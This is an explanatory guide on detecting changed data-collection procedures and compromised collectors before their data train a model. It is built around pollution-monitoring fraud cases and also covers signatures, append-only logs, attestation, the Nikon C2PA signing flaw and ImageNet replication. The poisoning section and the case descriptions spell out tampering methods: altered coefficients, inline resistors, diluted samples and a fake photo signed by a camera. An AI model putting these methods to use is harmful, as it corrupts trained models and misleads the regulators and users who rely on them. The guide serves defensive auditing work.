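# How to detect changed data collection procedures and compromised collectors before their data trains a model

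## What can go wrong between the source of the data and the training set?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. To produce a model that recognises polluting factories, a training procedure works through many records of factories, called the training set, and adjusts the model until its answers fit them. If the records are false, the model learns false rules. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI* that anyone who can change the training data can therefore influence the model without touching it.

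The people who train a model seldom gather all its data themselves. They buy records from contractors, pay annotators to label them, collect sensor readings, or use programs that copy web pages. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) explains that models needed so much data that their makers had to automate and outsource its collection, and trustworthy human supervision was lost as a result. An auditor checking the data therefore has to ask about people and machines they may never have seen.

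The data supply chain is the sequence of people, devices and programs that data pass through from the source to the training set. A collector is whatever makes the record, whether a person, a sensor, a web crawler or a program that pulls in a feed.

### One record, from the chimney to the training set

Suppose a regulator wants a model that estimates air pollution around factories and flags factories whose treatment equipment has stopped working. It trains the model on readings from sensors at the factories, labels written by inspectors from a contracted firm, and an automated weather feed. This regulator is hypothetical, but China runs a monitoring system with much the same parts, and many of the real cases below come from there. Shenzhen Ecology and Environment Bureau's *污染源自动监控系统概述、运维、比对检测以及自行监测等工作要求与相关案例的解读培训* (2026), a set of training slides on the automatic monitoring of pollution sources,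 includes dozens of them. In September 2026, China's environment minister still called fraud by monitoring agencies serious, according to *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

At one factory, a probe in the chimney draws in gas, and a tube carries it to an analyser that measures nitrogen oxides. The analyser sends a signal to an industrial computer in the same hut, where software multiplies it by a coefficient to get a concentration. The computer passes the concentration to a data logger, which sends it over the network to the regulator's platform. The factory has the most to lose from a high reading, yet it owns all this equipment and pays the contractor who cleans the probe, runs test gases through the analyser and replaces worn parts.

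Meanwhile, a program fetches the hour's wind and temperature from a weather service. An inspector visits, looks at the treatment equipment and labels it "working" or "not working", and a clerk at the inspector's firm uploads the label. Finally, the regulator's program converts units, throws out values that look impossible, matches the reading, weather and label by place and hour, and writes them as a single row in the training set.

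That last program deserves as much scrutiny as the probe. In November 2026, India's Central Pollution Control Board said that its data system leaves out particulate readings above the monitors' calibrated range (EconoTimes, *India Pollution Board Says System Excludes Above-Range Air Readings*, 2026). Delhi's record can therefore have gaps in the hours when the air is worst, even when every sensor works.

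A row's provenance is the record of where the data point came from and what people and programs did to it. For each row, it should include which analyser made the reading, the coefficient used, who last serviced the analyser, and which program and version processed the result. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count provenance as part of the dataset, along with the raw data, their encoded forms and the labels.

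The auditor also needs to compare the provenance with the agreed procedure, the written rules for what the collectors record, from where, when, how, and who does the work. China's State Council's *生态环境监测条例* (2025), the national regulation on environmental monitoring, requires companies to write a plan that sets the monitoring points, the quantities to measure, the frequency and the method. In the running example, the procedure would also name the weather station and require inspectors to judge the equipment in person. Without such a document, an auditor can detect a change in the data but has no basis for calling it wrong.

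### Five causes, one shift

Suppose the factory's average nitrogen oxide concentration falls from 60 milligrams per cubic metre in March to 50 in April. The drop could have five kinds of explanation.

The regulator may have authorised a change of method. If the analyser had been reading 20 per cent too high, the true figure was always 50, and an approved correction lowers the recorded figure to match. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved such a correction in April 2023 for a widely used monitor of PM2.5, airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. EPA (2024) found that these monitors read about 20 per cent above the reference samplers beside them. The manufacturer released the correction as a firmware update that June, and the agency later applied it to hourly readings going back to 2017. The original values stayed in the database, and a quick-reference sheet from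 EPA (2024) gives the method codes that distinguish raw readings from corrected ones.

Someone may also break the written rules for collecting data, whether by mistake, to save effort or by design. Suppose the rules require readings from all 24 hours of the day. In March, readings average 110 during the four hours of furnace start-up and 50 during the other twenty, which gives 60 overall. In April, the contractor begins to mark start-up hours as "maintenance", which excludes them, and the average falls to 50. One power company in the Shenzhen slides marked hours of normal generation as "furnace drying", which removed four hourly readings above its permit limit from the valid data. Inspectors and testers break the rules too, often to save work. One testing firm copied three oxygen readings from another round of tests instead of taking new ones.

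A fault is a wrong output that nobody intended. If the sampling tube cracks and clean air makes up a sixth of what reaches the analyser, a true value of 60 is recorded as 50. Faults can cause far larger errors. At one boiler described in the Shenzhen slides, dust had clogged the probe of a particle monitor, which showed 3 milligrams per cubic metre when a manual measurement gave 12.

With a compromised collector, an adversary controls or influences the output. Here a member of the factory's staff opens the software and lowers the coefficient by a sixth. (Plainly this breaks the agreed procedure as well. The reason for a separate name is that the collector's own records and habits may look perfectly normal while somebody else decides what comes out of it.)

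And the air may really have become cleaner because the factory improved its gas treatment. Drift is a change in the data that comes from a change in the world. Some writers use the word more broadly. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, also counts an upstream switch from miles to kilometres as drift. That switch is a change of method, which an auditor would treat quite differently from cleaner air.

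| Cause | At the factory | True average, March to April | Recorded average, March to April | What to do with the April rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised change | Approved correction of an analyser that read 20% high | 50 to 50 | 60 to 50 | Keep them, and correct March |
| Departure | Contractor drops the start-up hours | 60 to 60 | 60 to 50 | Recover the missing hours or leave the month out |
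| Fault | Clean air leaks into the sampling tube | 60 to 60 | 60 to 50 | Discard them, unless someone can measure the leak |
| Compromised collector | Someone lowers the coefficient by a sixth | 60 to 60 | 60 to 50 | Set aside everything from this sensor |
| Real change | Better treatment of the gas | 60 to 50 | 60 to 50 | Keep both months |

Plotting all the readings, rather than just averaging them, would expose the missing start-up hours because the high values are gone. It would help much less in telling apart the approved correction, a steady leak, the lowered coefficient and a uniformly cleaner process. Each of these multiplies every reading by five sixths, so they produce the same distribution as well as the same mean.

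According to the NSA guidance, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. This rule of thumb may help in deciding which alarm to look at first, but it is a weak test. A firmware update like EPA's or new treatment equipment can shift a monitor's readings in a single day, and a manager could falsify data gradually by reducing a coefficient by one per cent every month.

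Poisoning means placing or altering training data in order to change what a model learns. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) gives the simple example of a data collector who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as "passenger jet", so that a model trained on it is more likely to make the same mistake. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which aim to change the model's behaviour on particular inputs, from untargeted ones, which degrade it broadly. In a targeted attack, a factory might want the model to treat its own night-time emissions as normal, without caring how the model handles the rest of the city. Most of the cheating in the Chinese cases was not poisoning in this sense, as far as anyone can tell, because the companies wanted to meet an emission limit. A model trained on their readings would still learn the same falsehood, so an auditor of training data also has to look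 for people who falsified data for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Three ways to compromise a collector

An adversary can alter the collector's software. According to the Shenzhen slides, staff at a building-materials company changed the nitrogen oxide coefficient in the industrial computer from 1.533 to 1.2 or 1 on eight occasions, which lowered the readings to about 78 or 65 per cent of their real values (1.2 and 1, divided by 1.533). Another analyser in the slides could hold two coefficients and apply one or the other depending on the oxygen level. An operator could set it to use an honest coefficient for test gas and a false one for chimney gas, so it would pass the standard calibration check. Replacing the whole instrument with a doctored one, which *NoiSense* (2017) lists among the physical attacks on industrial sensors, has much the same effect.

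The data can also change in transit. A paper company wired two variable resistors into the line between its analyser and the transmission module. The analyser measured correctly, but one knob changed the current that represented nitrogen oxides and the other changed the current for oxygen. The data logger then uploaded the altered values. A court gave the defendant a suspended seven-month sentence and a fine of 30,000 yuan.

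Finally, an adversary can alter the surroundings a device measures without touching the device or its wiring. A meat-processing company put a plastic bucket inside its wastewater outlet, ran in tap water to dilute the sewage, and let the automatic sampler draw from the bucket. *Sensor Security* (2022) explains that this works because a transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into a signal, cannot distinguish a genuine input from a false one. China's rules on falsified monitoring data, *环境监测数据弄虚作假行为判定及处理办法*, treat covering, blocking or spraying a sampling inlet as tampering with the data. In a Chinese criminal case on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, five defendants had obstructed sampling machines or told others to do so, and the court treated this physical interference as disrupting a computer system.

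Data from the other collectors in the example can go wrong in the same three ways. Someone could tamper with the program that fetches the weather, change the figures on their way to it, or warm the thermometer, as in the case of a heated weather sensor in Paris. An inspector's labels can change on the tablet or between the firm and the regulator. A factory that knows the hour of the visit can also switch on its treatment equipment beforehand, so that an honest inspector accurately labels conditions the factory has staged. A web crawler's surroundings are the web pages it visits, which an adversary can sometimes rewrite by buying an expired domain.

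### Why the check belongs before training

If the regulator discovers the altered coefficient before training, it can fix the problem by deleting about 720 hourly rows for April and perhaps paying for some new measurements. After training, deleting those rows no longer fixes the model, because their influence is mixed with that of every other record across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The regulator can clean the data and train again, or try to correct the finished model, which Goldblum and colleagues list as a separate family of defences. The NSA guidance also suggests a cheap remedy, outnumbering a few poisoned examples with sound ones, but notes that it works only during training.

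The extra cost of a late repair depends on the model. A regulator could probably retrain a small model overnight. A company that has spent months training a large one cannot redo it that quickly, and other developers may already have built on it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe checking a dataset before paying for training as common practice. Under the NSA guidance, data should be checked before they enter storage and again when a training run opens the database, and the run should be aborted if the database's certificate fails.

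Retraining also doesn't undo decisions already made. EPA's correction involved no model and no wrongdoing, but it affected pollution plans, permit applications that rely on five years of background readings, and the assessment of which areas meet the national standard. The agency could at least recompute the past readings, because it had kept the raw values and knew the formula.

Checking data early also has a drawback, because a strict filter discards some sound data. The sound data that look strangest, such as readings from a day of heavy smoke, may be the most useful for training the model.

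### What the auditor has to work with

Sometimes the auditor has only the data. A company that buys a finished dataset is usually in this position, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that developers increasingly build on components without being able to see how they were made. The data alone can still reveal a lot. A humidity meter at a glass factory read about 1 per cent from August 2024 to January 2025, when the true figure was around 10 per cent, and anyone who plotted the series would have wondered why. But at least four of the five explanations for the fall from 60 to 50 remain possible when the auditor has only the numbers.

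An independent measurement narrows down the possible explanations. EPA had reference samplers next to many of its monitors and sent portable ones around the country for audits. If a portable analyser at the factory reads 60 in April while the factory's own analyser reads 50, the gas has not become cleaner, and the auditor can look for a leak or an altered setting. If both read 50, either the process improved or the regulator corrected the instrument.

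An auditor with access to the collectors can find the leak or read the coefficient off the screen. China's State Council allows inspectors to demand explanations, search information systems, seal suspect equipment and take their own measurements on site. A private buyer of data has only the access its contract provides.

The collection records will include the approval of a new correction, if there was one, and the contractor's maintenance visits. According to Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation* (2026), the new regulation requires contractors to be able to show how they produced a number. Records can also be false, and exposing a false one often takes a second record. For example, a testing company's printed slip put its staff at a factory's sampling point at 10:50 one morning in March 2025, but the video showed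 them arriving at 11:47.

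## What records make a departure from the procedure provable?

The testing company's printed slip was useful evidence because it gave a place and a time. If it had recorded only that staff visited the site "in the morning", the video would not have contradicted it. An auditor can prove a departure when the agreed procedure contains a definite statement and some record shows that the statement is false. Much of the work of proving a departure therefore comes before any data arrive, when the buyer and the supplier write down what will count as following the procedure.

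### Turning an agreement into checkable statements

Suppose the regulator's agreement with the factory requires "hourly readings from calibrated sensors". An hourly reading could be the average of sixty one-minute values or a single value taken on the hour. A sensor calibrated three years ago arguably still counts as calibrated. The contractor who marks furnace start-up as "maintenance" can reply that nobody expects readings during maintenance.

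The regulator can repair the agreement by asking, for each phrase, what record would show that someone had broken it. The figures below are invented.

| Words in the agreement | Checkable statement | Record that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "hourly" | Each value averages at least 45 valid one-minute readings. Every hour has a row, even if the row only gives the reason for a missing value. | One-minute readings, and a count of rows (720 for April) |
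| "readings" | Nitrogen oxides from 0 to 300 mg per cubic metre, with the raw signal beside the result. Higher readings stay in the file, marked "above range". | The raw signal multiplied by the coefficient |
| "calibrated" | Within the past seven days, the analyser read a known test gas, fed in at the probe, to within 5 per cent. | Test-gas readings and the gas supplier's certificate |
| "sensors" | Analyser 041, firmware 3.2, coefficient 1.533 | The device's own report of its settings |
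| (nothing) | "Maintenance" applies only to hours with a numbered work order. | Work orders and the factory's gate log |
| (nothing) | The supplier gives 14 days' notice of any change of device, firmware, coefficient, location or instructions, and names the hour it starts. | Change notices, compared with the fields above |

These fields would distinguish between several explanations for April's fall from 60 to 50. An approved correction leaves a change notice. The missing start-up hours appear as maintenance without work orders. A leak in the sampling tube dilutes the test gas as well as the sample, if that gas enters at the probe rather than directly into the analyser.

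If someone lowers the coefficient by a sixth, the field shows 1.278 with no notice to explain the change. If they leave 1.533 in the field and change only the result, the auditor can multiply the raw signal of 39.1 by 1.533 and get 59.9, not the recorded 50. If they also lower the raw signal to 32.6, the multiplication matches the result, and detecting the change requires evidence from the device itself.

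A broken analyser cannot wait 14 days for its replacement, so the agreement should allow an emergency swap with notice within, say, 24 hours. It should also limit these exceptions, or factories will call every change an emergency. Tolerances have to balance false alarms against room for manipulation. If the rule demanded sixty valid minutes in every hour, honest factories would break it every week and the auditor would soon stop looking at the alarms. But a 5 per cent calibration tolerance would let a manager lower every reading by 4 per cent without breaking the rule.

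The record for an inspector's label should include the version of the labelling instructions, the inspector's identity, arrival and departure times, a photograph of the equipment, and the original label if someone later revised it. Arrival times and locations are personal data about the inspectors, so the agreement should also limit who sees them. A web crawler's record would include the page's address, the time of the visit, and the crawler's version.

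### What dataset descriptions record

Ordinary dataset documentation falls well short of proving a departure from the procedure. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on those that accompany electronic components. The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how and when they gathered the records, how they cleaned and labelled them, and who will maintain the dataset. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to reflect on their choices, so they did not intend anyone to automate the answers.

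The prose answers in a datasheet help a buyer decide whether a dataset suits a purpose, but they are poor evidence in a dispute. A datasheet for the factory data might say that a contractor calibrates the analysers weekly but not give the calibration result for 9 April or any other date.

Machine-readable descriptions have a stricter form. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, lists a dataset's files, its tables and columns, and the type of value in each column. It can include a code for each file that lets a program confirm it has the right file, and an extension adds fields about collection and labelling. A program can then check that a column of numbers contains numbers, but it can't detect that a 50 should have been a 60.

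Both kinds of description mostly cover the dataset as a whole. If a coefficient changes one afternoon in one of three hundred factories, the whole description may still be accurate. An auditor needs the same details for each row, or at least for each batch.

The NSA and its partner agencies treat missing or altered metadata (data that describe other data) as a security risk, and they recommend checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training. The consistency check is probably more revealing, because filling in every field on a form is easier than keeping false entries consistent with other records. For example, a form might list a calibration on a day when the gate log shows no visitors.

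### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single 60 in the file to a 50 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

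Suppose the factory computes the hash of its April file on 1 May and sends the hash to the auditor. In June, the auditor computes the hash of the file in the regulator's database. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the file since 1 May. The match is not evidence of who made the file or what happened in April. The auditor must receive the hash separately from the file, because anyone who can replace the file could also replace a hash stored beside it.

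A digital signature also identifies the sender. The signing device holds a private key, a long secret number, and the auditor has the matching public key. The device computes a signature from the record's hash and the private key, then sends it with the record. The auditor's program checks the signature against the record and the public key. If the signature method is sound, the check succeeds only when the signature came from the matching private key and the record is unchanged. A certificate, signed by an organisation the auditor trusts, links the public key to a particular device.

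The auditor learns from a successful test that something holding the private key signed exactly these characters. A thief with a copy of the key could have signed them. The device could also have signed the wrong time because someone had set back its clock. A cheat could resend Tuesday's low reading on Wednesday with a valid signature, so the signed record needs a running number as well as a time. The running number also exposes deletions, since a jump from 8,411 to 8,413 means a record is missing.

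NSA and its partners recommend that suppliers sign original data and that whoever revises the data sign the revision. They also advise using quantum-resistant signatures, which are designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. This matters for training data because a buyer may need to check a signature years after the data was signed.

### What a signed reading shows

For example, the record for the one o'clock reading on 12 April contains the analyser's serial number, the firmware version, running number 8,412, a raw signal of 32.6, a coefficient of 1.533 and a result of 50. The signature is valid so, assuming nobody has stolen the key, the auditor knows that analyser 041 sent this reading and that nobody altered it afterwards.

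The gas in the chimney may still have contained 60. Clean air could have entered the sampling tube through a crack, or a staff member could have pumped it in. The analyser would then have measured the mixture correctly and signed an accurate record, so the signature is not evidence that the gas was undisturbed.

Which device holds the signing key also matters. Having the data logger sign the readings is cheaper, because the factory can keep its old analyser, but it leaves everything before the logger open to tampering.

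| What someone does | If the data logger signs the result | If the analyser signs the raw signal |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk edits the value after upload | The signature fails | The signature fails |
| Staff lower the coefficient in the industrial computer | The signature passes | The signed signal and the result no longer agree |
| Staff fit a variable resistor between analyser and logger | The signature passes | The altered signal no longer matches its signature |
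| Clean air enters the sampling tube | The signature passes | The signature passes |

The paper company with the two resistors would have passed every check on a logger that signs its records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns more generally that hashes and signatures verify data only against the source, and do not cover changes someone made before the data was published.

### Append-only logs

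A supplier that signs its own files can alter April's records in May and sign the new version too. Both versions then have valid signatures, and the auditor may see only the second. An append-only log is meant to prevent this by letting people add entries but not change old ones unnoticed.

The simplest kind is a chain of hashes. Each hour, a program takes the new record together with the hash of the previous entry and computes a new hash from the two:

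hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes the entry for 12 April, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But the supplier could recompute the whole chain in seconds, so the protection depends on someone outside keeping a copy of an earlier hash. For example, if the factory sends the auditor the latest hash every evening, the auditor can use the one from 12 April to detect any later change to the records up to that evening. A dishonest supplier might still keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to a buyer. The regulator and the buyer would find out only by comparing their hashes.

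For large logs, programs often arrange the hashes in a tree. They hash each record, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record belongs under a given root, the supplier shows the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. Each level halves the number of hashes, so the proof needs ten neighbouring hashes for a record among April's 720 rows and about twenty for one among a million.

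The log proves that a record existed in this form by the time an outsider received the hash, but not that the record was true or that every reading reached the log. The interval between hashes matters because it limits how long a manager has to decide whether to falsify a reading. An hourly hash leaves less than an hour, while a monthly one lets the manager wait until the average comes out above the permit limit and then choose which hours to change.

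The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only record of changes so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. For example, a developer who permanently crops or resizes an image should add the new version as a new entry and note the change. The agencies accept that developers may sometimes have to delete old material. A log that holds only hashes makes deletion easier, since the supplier can delete the material and leave its hash in the chain.

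### Attestation

Device attestation is signed evidence about the hardware and software that a device is running. For the analyser, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals a private key inside a security chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the analyser starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it. The chip stores these hashes in a form that later software cannot erase.
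3. The auditor sends the analyser a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the stored hashes.
5. The auditor tests the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The random number prevents the factory from replaying an answer that it saved before changing the software. A correct answer proves that a device with this chip started up with approved software, but that software could still have flaws, or someone could have interfered with it while it was running.

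It is easy to forget to hash the settings. The coefficient is probably stored in a separate file, and if the hashes do not cover that file, an analyser with a false coefficient will pass. The analyser from the Shenzhen slides is a harder case because it could apply one coefficient to test gas and another to chimney gas. If the manufacturer sold that feature as standard, the software would be on the approved list, and only the settings would show how the factory was using it.

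### The Nikon certificates

Camera makers have already tried signing pictures at the source in a commercial product. C2PA is an industry standard for content credentials, which are signed records attached to a picture or other file that show its origin and edits. Nikon added these credentials to its Z6III camera with firmware released on 27 August 2025, mainly for news organisations and others whose work requires a high level of trust.

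Eight days later, the company confirmed a fault that photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several exposures in one picture, accepted a raw file from another camera that had no credentials. His Z6III then signed the result as a picture it had taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that the company suspended the service on 5 September.

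In the following weeks, Horshack used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, wrote a program to encode it in Nikon's raw format, and inserted the encoded data into a file from his second camera. He then used the same flaw to get the Z6III to sign the fake picture, without stealing a key or breaking the signature method.

Nikon then invalidated every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the full email to users, which warned that credentials on their existing images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too, because nothing in an ordinary credential distinguished their pictures from Horshack's.

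Cancelling the certificates did not fully solve the problem either. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the common checking tools did not, by default, look up whether a certificate was still valid, so they kept approving Horshack's pictures until he changed the setting. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that the signing service was still off in August 2026.

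A developer who bought signed photographs in early September 2025 could have found every signature valid, but would have been wrong to rely on them two weeks later. It therefore makes sense to keep the signatures and certificates with the data and check them again just before training, with the lookup for cancelled certificates turned on.

Some camera makers are adding checks on the scene itself. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's technology can verify that a camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. A scene staged with real objects would presumably still pass.

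### Fixing the data before the audit

An honest log is of limited use if the supplier can choose which data to show after learning what the auditor will check. Suppose the regulator runs a portable analyser near the chimney for a week without telling the factory. If the factory learns the results before it submits its April file, it can adjust the file to match.

A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The supplier picks a long random number r, computes the hash c = H(r, data), and gives c to the auditor. This commits the supplier to the data without revealing them. Later the supplier hands over r and the data, and the auditor recomputes the hash. If it equals c, these are the data the supplier had at the start.

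The random number r keeps the data secret in the meantime. A whole-number reading from 0 to 300 has only 301 possible values, so without r the auditor could hash all of them in an instant and see which one matched.

Commitments also make it safe to check only a sample. The factory arranges April's 720 rows in a hash tree and sends the root to the auditor. The auditor chooses 30 rows at random only after receiving the root, because a factory that knew the choice beforehand would need to correct at most 30 rows. The factory must then show those rows with the hashes that connect them to the root. If 36 of the 720 rows are false, the sample will include at least one of them about 79 per cent of the time.

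Sampling a false row helps only if the auditor can recognise it as false, which here would take a portable reading for the same hour. The agreement should also allow only one commitment per month and set a deadline for it. Otherwise the factory could commit to several versions of April's data and open whichever looked best.

### What official guidance and law require

The NSA guidance of May 2025 recommends the hashes, signatures and signed record of changes described above. It also advises buyers to consider requiring each data supplier to certify formally that its systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for compromised data could honestly sign such a certificate.

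The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI supply chains recommends a standardised and documented method for collecting data, but its advice on data includes no test of whether collectors followed that method. It describes methods for tracking every change to a dataset since its creation as still in development. The Centre's summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on quarantining and testing data before use in the current version, which agencies from seven other countries joined.

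Neither document is binding, but Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will be for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and those in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The article's current text, *Data and data governance*, requires developers to have data management practices that cover how the data was collected and where it came from.

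Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, the European Union postponed the compliance date for developers of Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for developers of Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Without the others, it is hard to know how detailed collection records will have to be.

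It is also unclear who would notice a false record. Among the systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, outside bodies currently assess only biometric ones, so most other developers will judge their own compliance.

A different article may help auditors more. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the developer of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies its "tools, services, components, or processes" to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. The list does not name datasets, but a contractor who collects data might count as supplying a service. If so, the developer could use the agreement to demand calibration logs.

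California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish what the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes as high-level summaries of their training data, covering 12 categories of information. These include where the data came from, when the developer collected them and whether collection continues, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

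xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn AB 2013, California's AI training data transparency law. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the company considers the disclosures a forced surrender of trade secrets, but finds the law modest on its face. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that in March a federal court refused to block enforcement while the case continues. The company has appealed, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

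A summary of this kind would hardly help the auditor at the factory, because "Hourly sensor readings, 2024 to the present, collection continuing" would be accurate under all five explanations for April. A buyer who wants the raw signals, the test-gas results and a hash every evening will have to require them in the contract.

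## How does a changed procedure show up in the data?

A buyer without calibration logs or change notices can still compare a new batch of data with an old one. To interpret a difference, the buyer needs to know roughly how much two batches differ when collectors honestly try to follow the same written procedure. The best-known experiment on this used photographs.

### Repeating the ImageNet procedure

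ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2012 to compare image-recognition models. Its makers searched Flickr and similar sites for pictures of 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish". They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out those that showed the class.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated these steps to build a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They showed workers grids of 48 pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, with instructions derived from the original ones. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The team also included some original ImageNet pictures in the grids to measure their selection frequencies, then drew ten new pictures per class with a matching distribution of frequencies.

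Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures, with the best model dropping from 83 per cent to 72. Random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop. If years of tuning models to the old test pictures had caused it, the newer and more heavily tuned models should have lost more accuracy than the old ones, but they lost slightly less.

The team suspected small differences in how people had judged the pictures. To see how much selection mattered, they built two more test sets from the same pool, changing only the rule for choosing pictures. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original ImageNet pictures.

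| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any picture that at least 70% of workers picked | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The pictures that most workers picked | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A datasheet might cover this rule in half a sentence, yet changing it moved accuracy by 14 points.

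A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the fall to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile rigged to land heads every time. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads all ten times, about one in 1,024, those coins match the rigged pile's results but still land heads only half the time on the next flip. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a filter and the Flickr pictures had not, so a high measured frequency was more often due to chance for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one.

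In a simplified model, they show that when n workers judge each picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has the intended distribution and the rest looks like unfiltered Flickr. Here α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies on Flickr. If both equal 2, the share is 71 per cent with ten workers and 91 per cent with forty. No finite number of workers brings the share to 100 per cent.

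Engstrom and colleagues then had forty workers judge each picture. The original pictures averaged 85.2 per cent and the new ones 80.7, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first experiment. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average accuracy gap of 11.7 points. They then reran the matching on the first team's own ratings, using five workers per picture instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14. This is good evidence for their explanation because it doesn't depend on the new workers.

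The first team compared average selection frequencies, 0.73 against 0.71. The match looked reassuring because the team had used the same ratings to choose the pictures. An auditor checking a filtering step therefore needs some ratings that nobody used for the filtering.

Researchers have since offered other explanations. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) pointed to pictures with more than one correct label, which they estimated made up 48 per cent of the new set and 16 per cent of the original. When they credited 315 models for naming any correct object, the gap shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points.

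However, those two percentages come from separate relabelling projects. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the original set and found several valid labels on 33.3 per cent of pictures, about twice the earlier 16 per cent. In a smaller hand count that Anzaku and colleagues cite, the figures for the two sets were 30.0 and 34.4 per cent. Some of the difference between 16 and 48 per cent may therefore come from a change in labelling procedure.

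Simple labelling mistakes matter too. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined pictures from the new set that models tend to get wrong. When another 36 models were tested on those pictures, 49 per cent of their errors were on mislabelled ones.

### Comparing an old batch with a new one

A two-sample test measures how different two batches are and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if both came from the same process. That frequency is the p-value. Researchers commonly raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5 per cent. The false alarm rate, the share of sound data that the test wrongly flags, is then 5 per cent.

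For a single numerical field, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, a program computes the share of each batch at or below it, and the test result is the largest gap between the two shares. Take the contractor who labels furnace start-up as "maintenance". In March, suppose that the four start-up hours of each day read above 80 milligrams and the other twenty read below. At 80, the share is 20/24, or 83 per cent, for March and 100 per cent for April, a gap of 0.17. With 744 readings in March and 600 in April, chance would produce a gap above about 0.075 only 5 per cent of the time, so the test raises an alarm. (This assumes independent readings. Neighbouring hours in a chimney resemble each other, so the real threshold should be higher.)

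Testing each field separately misses changes in how the fields relate. Suppose an inspector visits 100 factories a month and labels 20 of them "not working". In March, 20 factories have high readings, and 18 of those are labelled "not working". In April, the inspector stays at the hotel and picks 20 factories at random to label "not working". If 20 factories again have high readings, only about four of them will have that label. The label column still contains 20 per cent "not working", and the readings column still contains 20 per cent high readings.

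Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, compared ways to detect change in five families of artificial data where the inputs keep their distribution but the rule linking them to the label changes. Simple tests of one column at a time missed the change in four families and caught it in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data generator coded the label. Tests that used all the columns together found the change in all five.

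One test that uses all the columns is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score for any two rows x and y:

similarity(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

Identical rows score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and researchers often set it to the median distance between rows. The program then averages the scores over pairs of rows:

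MMD² = (average within the old batch) + (average within the new batch) − 2 × (average between the batches)

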